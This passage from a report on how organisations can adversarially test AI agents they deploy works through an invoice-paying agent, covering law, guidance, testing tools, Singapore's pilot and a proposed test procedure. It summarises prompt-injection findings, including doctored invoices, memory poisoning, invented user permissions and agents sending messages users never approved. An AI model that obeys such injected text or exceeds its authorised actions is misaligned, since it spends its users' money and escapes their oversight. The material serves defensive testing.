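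"Mediocracy" fits less well, because in the interviews it depended on regulators who punished the worst offenders, and most organisations that deploy agents have no regulator checking their tests. Customers' security questionnaires and certificates could have a similar effect if a firm did just enough to fill in the form. But the invoice firm has an incentive that many of the interviewees' employers lacked, since a hijacked agent would spend the firm's own money.

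An organisation that rents its agent has even less authority to fix what testing finds. If the invoice firm finds that hidden text in a PDF can redirect a payment, it can report this to the supplier, lower the payment limit or stop using the agent, but it can't repair the PDF reader. One medium-sized business told DSIT's interviewers that its new customer-records software didn't support multi-factor authentication, a basic protection for logins. The business had pointed this out during installation but adopted the software anyway.

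### What the law asks of deployers

Legal requirements for adversarial testing fall mostly on the companies that make powerful models. The EU's AI Act distinguishes providers, who develop an AI model or system, from deployers, who use one in their work. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to test them adversarially since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce this duty since August 2026. The duty covers the model but not the tools that a customer later connects to it, such as a mailbox or a payment tool.

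Deployers have more duties under the Act when a system is high-risk, such as one that screens job applicants. They must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works, keep its logs for at least six months and report serious incidents. The Act does not require them to test the system by attacking it. The provider must make a high-risk system resistant to attack, and a firm that builds such a system for its own use can count as the provider, so building an agent rather than renting one can also change a firm's legal duties.

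These high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. The EU has moved to postpone them until December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, so a firm with a high-risk agent should check which date applies to it. The invoice firm has less to worry about, because paying suppliers isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

An older law, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, may come closer to requiring a test. It requires organisations that handle personal data to have, where appropriate, a process for regularly testing their security measures. Invoices from self-employed suppliers contain names and bank details, so this could well apply to the invoice agent. But the regulation doesn't specify the kind of test, and a firm could argue that a conventional one was enough.

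In the United States, the new state laws on frontier AI apply to large developers and mainly address catastrophic risks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires these developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028. A model maker could comply with all three laws even if thousands of its customers ran agents that nobody had tested against attacks.

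The most specific advice to deployers has no legal force. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* was written by six cyber agencies from five countries. NSA (2026) and its partners released it on 30 April, and CISA (2026) announced it the next day. It tells organisations to model threats before deployment, increase an agent's independence only gradually, and require human approval for high-impact actions. Under the guidance, designers or operators should decide which actions need approval and never leave that choice to the agent.

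The guidance is slightly confusing about who should do the red teaming. The passage under that heading is in a chapter mainly for developers and vendors, and operators (roughly, deployers) "may want to reference" it when choosing an agent. Two chapters later, in a list of monitoring advice, the agencies tell vendors and operators to conduct regular red team exercises aimed at agents' behaviour. An operator who read only the passage under the heading could easily conclude that someone else should do the testing. A later notice from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), published on 24 July, is clearer, recommending regular red teaming and adversarial testing to organisations considering agents.

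In their joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners write that organisations should use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Taken literally, this would also rule out much of what the invoice firm wants to do, because paying strangers' invoices without approval is hard to describe in those terms, even with a limit of 1,000 euros. The firm could follow the advice by having the agent prepare payments for a clerk to release, and would then have much less need for an elaborate test.

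### The case for leaving it to suppliers

Many firms would find it odd to attack their own software, since they don't try to break into their email program before using it. In the DSIT survey, 38% of businesses said security wasn't a major concern when they bought software because they bought from established companies. Many also use an external provider for cyber security, including 64% of small businesses and 70% of medium ones.

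Leaving the testing to the supplier has considerable advantages. The supplier has the code and the logs, can repair what it finds, and can spread the cost across its customers. If a supplier with 500 customers spends 500 person-days a year on attacks, each customer pays for one day and benefits from far more testing than it could do alone. Amateur tests by each customer might even do harm, if people saw a few attacks fail and concluded that they could safely raise the payment limit.

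But this argument assumes that the supplier does the testing, and customers seldom check. Only 15% of businesses in the DSIT survey had reviewed the risks from their immediate suppliers, and only 11% required suppliers to hold any certification. Large businesses did better, at 48% and 41%. Checking is also difficult because most makers of agents publish no results from their own safety tests. A supplier's reputation for good conventional software is weak evidence about its agents, which can fail without a bug in the code.

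A supplier also can't test decisions it doesn't make. It may not know that the firm lets two clerks add new bank accounts, or that the person who approves large payments relies on the agent's summary. The firm can check these things without knowing how to write an attack.

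## What a usable method would need

A firm that can't leave all the testing to its supplier and has no red team needs a method that a developer and an accounts clerk can follow. The failures in earlier tests give a fairly good idea of what that method would have to contain, and none of the frameworks described so far contains all of it.

### Eight requirements

1. **A threat model that starts from the agent's tools.** Palo Alto Networks' generic attacks gave a financial assistant a low risk score even though it had a tool for withdrawing money. A usable method would take the list of tools from the harness and ask the same questions about each. Who can write text that the agent reads before it uses this tool? What is the worst value the agent could pass to it? Does code, a person or only the model's judgement prevent that?
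2. **Connectors for the deployer's own agent.** Zhou and colleagues had to write an adapter for every toolkit they tested. A good connector would deliver attacks by the routes that strangers use, record each tool call and reset the agent's notes afterwards.
3. **Checks on actions as well as words.** Cartagena and Teixeira's models sometimes refused a request after already making the forbidden call. The method should compare the records before and after each run, and use a judge model only where the harm is in the text, such as a misleading message to the accounts department.
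4. **Attacks that someone keeps up to date and varies in technique.** CAISI's new attacks succeeded far more often than AgentDojo's standard ones, and He and colleagues found that thousands of attacks can share a few tricks. The method should count techniques, and somebody has to maintain the collection.
5. **Default sample sizes.** The written guides recommend repeating tests but don't say how often, and even professionals get the numbers wrong. AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Pilot* (2025), a report from Singapore, includes an article by the co-founder of a testing company, who puts the number of prompts needed to catch a 0.01% failure rate with 99.99% confidence at about 10,000. The right number is about 92,000. With 10,000 prompts, the chance of seeing even one failure is only 63%.
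6. **A report that a manager can act on.** A long list of findings doesn't tell anyone whether to launch. For each weakness, the report should give the likely loss, the number of successes and attempts, the cheapest repair and the person who can make it.
7. **Triggers for retesting.** As in the release rule proposed earlier, any change to the agent should cancel the result. A rented agent also needs an expiry date, because the firm may not hear about changes.
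8. **A clear point at which to call a specialist.** The firm should get help if it can't see the agent's tool calls, if the agent fails again after a repair, or if the agent can run code or instruct other agents. It should also get help if one success could cost more than it can afford and only the model's judgement stands in the way.

### Three partial answers

Two open-source tools from 2026, ProofAgent Harness and AVISE, automate parts of this work. Singapore has instead paired organisations that use AI with firms that test it.

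| Requirement | ProofAgent Harness | AVISE | Singapore's paired tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Chooses attacks from a description of the agent's role | None | Deployer and tester agree on the risks |
| Connection | Developer sets it up | Connects to a model's interface | Deployer and tester build it |
| Checks on actions | Yes, if it receives the tool records | No | In some tests |
| Varied attacks | 11 families, all sent as user messages | One technique in the published test | Depends on the tester |
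| Sample size | No recommended number of runs | Recommends 100 runs | Depends on the tester |
| Report | Detailed, but without a pass mark | Readable, with general advice | Depends on the tester |
| Retesting triggers | None | None | No common rule |
| Specialist help | Expert sets up the test and reviews doubtful results | Recommends human review | Specialist takes part from the start |

*ProofAgent Harness* (Bousetouane, 2026) describes software in which AI agents carry out most of the test. A planner picks from a library of traps, such as fake policies, false authority and attempts to manipulate prices. An attacker works them into a conversation, which lasts 25 turns in the published experiments, and tries to use the target's earlier answers against it. Three judges, one told to be rigorous, one lenient and one contrarian, read the whole transcript and give marks out of 10 for qualities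 such as safety and resistance to manipulation. If they disagree too much, they can read one another's reasons and vote again. The final report links the scores to particular turns.

The software can catch some contradictions between an agent's words and its actions. In one test, a medical agent said it had escalated a case and added a clinical note, but the log contained neither tool call. A test that checked only the conversation would have missed this.

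The scores are harder to trust. Bousetouane, whose company develops the software, compared scores from a small model running on a local computer with scores from large commercial models. The medians differed by at most 0.4 points in seven of eight comparisons. In the eighth, the attacker asked a customer-support agent to write a short scene in which an employee gives in to pressure, and the agent's story confirmed which payment card was on file. The small model scored that conversation 9.0 and found no faults, while a large model scored it 6.6.

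Agreement between judges doesn't make them right either, and Bousetouane reports no comparison with human verdicts. Both sizes of model gave 7.2 to a coding agent that had handed over a protected data structure. A manager can't tell from that score whether to launch the agent. A more basic problem for the invoice firm is that ProofAgent Harness sends its attacks as user messages, so it wouldn't test how an agent handles a doctored invoice without further work. It also relies on an expert to set the goals and scoring rules beforehand.

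AVISE handles uncertainty better. In *AVISE*, Lempinen, Kemppainen and Raesalmi (2026) tested nine open language models, but no agents, with 25 versions of one jailbreak. The attacker pretends to worry that somebody else is planning a crime and asks for help to prevent it. When an attacker model adapted the messages to the target's replies, 108 of 225 attempts succeeded, according to the researchers' own reading of the transcripts. Only 19 succeeded with fixed messages.

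The software calculates a confidence interval and warns the user when a test has fewer than 100 runs. The published test triggered this warning because it used only 25 cases per model. One model failed 2 of its 25 cases, a rate of 8%, but the interval ran from 2% to 25%. A manager who saw only the 8% could easily think the test was much more precise than it was.

Lempinen and colleagues also found that a judge can work well in one test and badly in a very similar one. Of the successes it reported, 89% were real with adapted attacks but only 27% with fixed messages, because many of the fixed-message conversations had departed from the expected pattern. The sample report also recommends retraining the model, which the invoice firm can't do because it rents its model.

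### What Singapore learned from pairing deployers with testers

The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, launched its pilot in February 2025. The pilot involved 17 deployers and 16 testing firms, and its rules required an outside tester to examine the whole application as well as its model. Only three of the 17 systems used a language model to direct an agent's work, and seven of the tests included red teaming. Fifteen deployers treated inaccuracy as a priority and only three chose security, so the pilot is better evidence about testing AI applications in general than about attacking agents.

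The successor programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, began on 7 July 2025, according to OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026) reports that it had supported tests of 30 applications by May 2026. That total seems to include the pilot, because AI Verify Foundation's *Case Study Compendium* (2026) lists 17 cases from 2025 and 13 from 2026. At least two of the 13 were agents, bringing the total to at least five agents among the 30 applications.

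Many of the pilot's tests took both sides a combined 50 to 100 hours over two to four weeks, and a few took hundreds of hours. The most common difficulty was finding realistic test data, which affected 13 of the 17 cases. Five had trouble getting access to the application or with its speed, and four lacked detailed records of what happened inside it. AI Verify Foundation also found that people underestimated how much time they would need from experts in the deployer's business, and that non-technical staff often lacked tools they could use.

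The pilot's tests of agents show more clearly where the time goes. AI Verify Foundation's *On-demand Scam and Online Fact-checker Using Agentic Workflow* (2025) describes the testing of CheckMate, a volunteer-run service that checks suspicious messages for the public. CheckMate already had an interface for other software and kept logs, so the testing firm Advai connected to it in six hours. Human evaluation took another 115 hours, and building a semi-automated test took 16. Advai's experts wrote 386 prompts, partly because ready-made benchmarks had proved a weak guide to the agent's robustness.

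Connecting to SAVOS, a hiring agent, took much longer. AI Verify Foundation's *SAVOS, the Agentic AI Hiring Ally* puts the total effort at about 100 hours for the deployer and 120 for the tester, Asenion. Around 70 of those 220 hours went on configuration and integration, because at first testers could reach the main feature only by logging in like an ordinary user. The contrast with CheckMate's six hours is a good reason for ready-made connectors, and for asking about test access before buying an agent. AI Verify Foundation's *Tookitaki x Resaro* (2025), on an anti-money-laundering assistant, recommends planning for logs and traceability when designing a system.

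Asenion also used a clear stopping rule: it stopped testing a risk category as soon as one attack succeeded, or once it had 95% confidence that the failure rate was no more than 1%, which takes 299 tests without a failure. The rule works well for deciding whether to launch but is less useful for repairs, because the developer learns of at most one weakness in each category and may have to test again to find the next.

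The closest match to the invoice agent is an accounting agent from Earlybird, which reads emailed invoices, writes entries in a ledger and stores how it classified earlier transactions. AI Verify Foundation's *Agents for Financial Accounting and Reporting* describes a test with about 100 documents, some containing hidden instructions. The testing firm, Knovel Engineering, also tried to corrupt the agent's memory. Earlybird spent three days on the project and Knovel spent 25.

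Individual doctored documents did not affect later work. The result for memory is unclear, because the published account says only that the tests "highlighted the importance" of safeguards and human oversight. The report on the original pilot lacks detail too, because the organisers deliberately didn't ask for test results. It therefore can't show how many weaknesses a deployer can expect to find in 100 hours of work.

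Pairing solves the problem of who should attack the agent, but Asenion's 120 hours would cost $16,800 at the $140 an hour that researchers paid expert attackers in an earlier experiment. The Sandbox doesn't provide a software environment, so the firm would still need a test copy. In AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*, pilot participants ask for testing technology that doesn't require deep expertise in language models. They also ask for accreditation of testers, and Singapore announced an accreditation scheme on 18 May 2026.

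### A minimal procedure for the invoice agent

The procedure below is an illustration that nobody has tried. The hours are estimates for a firm that built its own agent and has a developer who knows the harness. The test copy is smaller than the one described earlier, with one kind of mailbox instead of ten tasks.

| Step | People | Runs | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. List the tools, the routes to them and the barriers | Developer, clerk | None | 6 |
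| 2. Send forbidden requests straight to the payment tool | Developer | 10 requests | 4 |
| 3. Build and connect a small test copy | Developer, clerk | None | 48 |
| 4. Process mailboxes without attacks | Developer, clerk | 20 | 4 |
| 5. Run different attacks, one per mailbox | Developer, clerk | 60 | 16 |
| 6. Revise ten attacks that nearly worked, four times each | Developer | 40 | 8 |
| 7. Review the results and decide | Developer, clerk, head of accounts | None | 6 |
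| Total | | 120 agent runs and 10 direct requests | 92 |

In step 2, the developer tries payments over 1,000 euros and payments to accounts that aren't on file. If any go through, the firm repairs the payment tool before doing anything else. These first two steps take ten hours and need no attack text, so a firm should do them even if it can't complete the rest.

The test copy in step 3 should contain a few weeks of invented notes, because an agent without a history could look more dangerous than the real invoice agent is. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) sent agents requests that went beyond what their users had authorised. With no earlier requests to learn from, Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out 29.9% of them. After up to ten legitimate requests, it carried out 7.0%.

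The 60 attacks should use at least 12 techniques and arrive in email text, attachments and purchase-order descriptions. The developer can get most of them from a toolkit and an attacker model that has read the agent's instructions. The clerk should suggest at least ten, based on frauds the firm has seen. An attack succeeds if the agent:

- requests a payment to an unknown account, even if the tool rejects it
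- saves a false account in its notes
- recommends that someone approve a bad invoice
- splits a large bill to get round the limit
- reveals another supplier's details

The stopping rule is as follows:

- If the developer can't connect the agent and see its tool calls within 40 hours, the firm calls the supplier or a specialist.
- If the agent handles fewer than 95% of genuine invoices correctly in step 4, the firm fixes that first.
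- If any attack succeeds, the team finishes the planned runs so that it can see the other weaknesses. It then repairs the agent, reruns the successful attacks and repeats steps 4 to 7 with 60 new attacks.
- If an attack succeeds in the second round, the firm calls a specialist or lets the agent only prepare payments for a clerk to release.
- If a complete round produces no successes, the agent can pay invoices below the limit to accounts on file. The result expires after six months or after any change to the model, instructions, tools or permissions.

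Testing stops after two rounds because each extra round gives an unsafe agent another chance to pass. If all 60 attacks fail, the upper limit on the attack success rate is near 5%, or about 22% if the attacks use only 12 distinct techniques and the variants add no further evidence. The 40 revised attacks don't lower either figure, because the developer chose them for having nearly worked.

This is much weaker evidence than the earlier release rule required for the most costly goal, so a person must still approve large payments and check the order and bank account without relying on the agent's message. At 500 euros per eight-hour day, 92 hours would cost 5,750 euros.

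### Could a simple test do more harm than good?

A short test by non-specialists could leave the firm worse off than no test would if a manager used a clean result to justify raising the payment limit. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's main experiment is a good reason to worry about this. They built an email assistant whose user had not authorised it to send anything. Fixed emails asking it to send a reply succeeded 0.67% of the time, but an attacker model that could revise its emails succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, usually by inventing an earlier message in which the user gave permission.

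If the invoice firm tested its agent with 60 fixed emails that had the same low success rate, all 60 would fail about two times in three. The firm might then approve an agent that a persistent attacker could hijack almost every time.

Much of what made the stronger attack work doesn't require an expert. The attacker model had the assistant's instructions, and its first email succeeded in 61.4% of cases. The invoice firm's developer also has the agent's instructions and can give them to an attacker model in a few minutes. The best emails against Claude Sonnet 4.6 also worked unchanged on other models, at rates from 63.3% on GPT-5.4 to 92.6% on Gemini 3 Pro. A shared, regularly updated collection of such emails could therefore help firms that can't run a long search themselves.

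This reduces the risk of false assurance, but a patient expert may still find something that 100 attacks missed. The test report should therefore name the exact powers the result supports, such as "payments under 1,000 euros to accounts on file", and never call the agent safe. A manager who wants to give the agent more power would need a new test.

### Limiting the agent before attacking it

Some of those 92 hours might be better spent on reducing what the agent can do. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian support this with an argument about situations that an agent can't tell apart. Suppose the firm receives an email from a supplier's mailbox saying that the supplier has changed banks. The message may be true, or an attacker may have hijacked the mailbox and sent exactly the same message. The agent sees the same evidence either way, so it must pay the new account with the same probability, *q*. It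 makes the fraudulent payment with probability *q* and blocks the genuine one with probability 1 − *q*. The two error rates add to 1, so training the model can reduce one only by increasing the other.

The firm can avoid this trade-off by getting more evidence, for instance by phoning the supplier on a number it already has. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that their proof doesn't show that such pairs will always exist, since that depends on what the agent can verify. They expect the pairs to become more common as agents become more autonomous.

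Meta's "Rule of Two", published in October 2025, is a design rule based on a similar concern. An agent working without supervision should have no more than two of these three abilities in a session: reading untrusted material, accessing sensitive systems or private data, and changing things or communicating with the outside world. The invoice agent has all three, so under the rule it would need a person's approval or some other reliable check before it paid anyone.

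Official advice also includes limits on access. The companion report on agents to Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists ten principles. The first is least privilege, which means giving a system only the access it needs, and the fifth is adversarial resilience. The principles are ordered from design to operation rather than by importance, which is a sensible order in which to do the work.

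For the invoice firm, this argument is largely right. Restricting payments to accounts on file might take a developer a day or two, and it would block the small payments to an attacker's account that topped the firm's ranking. Earlybird's test also offers some support. Knovel found the agent's memory relatively hard to manipulate because financial data has a fixed structure and leaves little room for free text.

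But limits have drawbacks, and they don't make testing unnecessary. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian point out that an agent completely isolated from outside claims would also ignore genuine approvals. An invoice agent that can't act on anything in an invoice is useless. Limits may also be weaker than they look. In another of their experiments, a colleague's email asked the agent to do a task that it could do and to send an outsider a message that nobody had approved. GPT-5.2 sent the message in 65% of scenarios. When the user said explicitly that outside messages needed approval, it still sent the message in 12%, although the same instruction stopped GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 completely. That limit was only an instruction to the model, and a firm that hadn't tested it might have mistaken it for a real barrier.

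The firm should limit the agent first, test those limits directly, and spend its remaining time attacking whatever the agent can still do. If a clerk releases every payment after an independent check, ten hours on the first two steps may be enough.

### An experiment to test the method

An experiment could test whether non-specialists can use such a method. Researchers would build four agents, one each for paying invoices, giving refunds, booking appointments and ordering supplies. Each agent would come in two versions, one with six planted flaws and one with those flaws repaired. The flaws should vary in difficulty. An easy one would be a payment limit that exists only in the agent's instructions. Others could be a PDF reader that passes on hidden text, notes that accept a false bank account, a payment reference that leaks prices, and approval messages that an outsider can influence. The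 hardest would appear only after an attacker had revised an attack several times.

The researchers would recruit 60 people and form three groups of 20:

- Developers and business staff without security experience would use the new method.
- A similar group, chosen at random from the same pool, would use an existing written guide.
- Experienced red-teamers would use whatever tools they liked.

The group with the written guide is necessary because the first group might do well only because its participants are capable. Everyone would get 40 hours to test one flawed agent and one repaired agent that does a different job, without knowing which was which. They would receive working test copies, but no threat model, attacker goals or list of places to plant an attack. Participants in many earlier comparisons were given these.

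The main measures would be:

- **Flaws found:** the share of planted flaws that each person identified, with more weight for costly ones.
- **False alarms:** reported flaws that an independent panel could not reproduce in 20 attempts. If the panel confirmed a flaw that nobody had planted, it would count as a separate discovery.
- **Hours:** the time spent on each step, including time spent investigating false alarms.
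- **Decisions:** whether the person would launch each agent, and how confident they were that no serious flaw remained.

The last measure would directly test whether a method gives false assurance. A method that helped people find more flaws but also made them overconfident about those they missed could still do harm.

The researchers should decide what counts as success before they start. They might call the method usable if its users found at least three quarters as many flaws as the experts, raised no more false alarms and approved no more of the flawed agents. If individual scores typically varied by about 20 percentage points, a study with 20 people in each group would measure the difference between two groups to within about 13 points either way, which is precise enough to detect only a large gap. At $140 an hour, the experts alone would cost $112,000.

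The ready-made test copies would leave out the work of connecting an agent, which took six hours for CheckMate and around 70 for SAVOS. The researchers could measure this work separately by timing a few firms as they connected their own agents. Someone other than the method's developers should plant the flaws, since developers would tend to choose flaws that their checklist covers.
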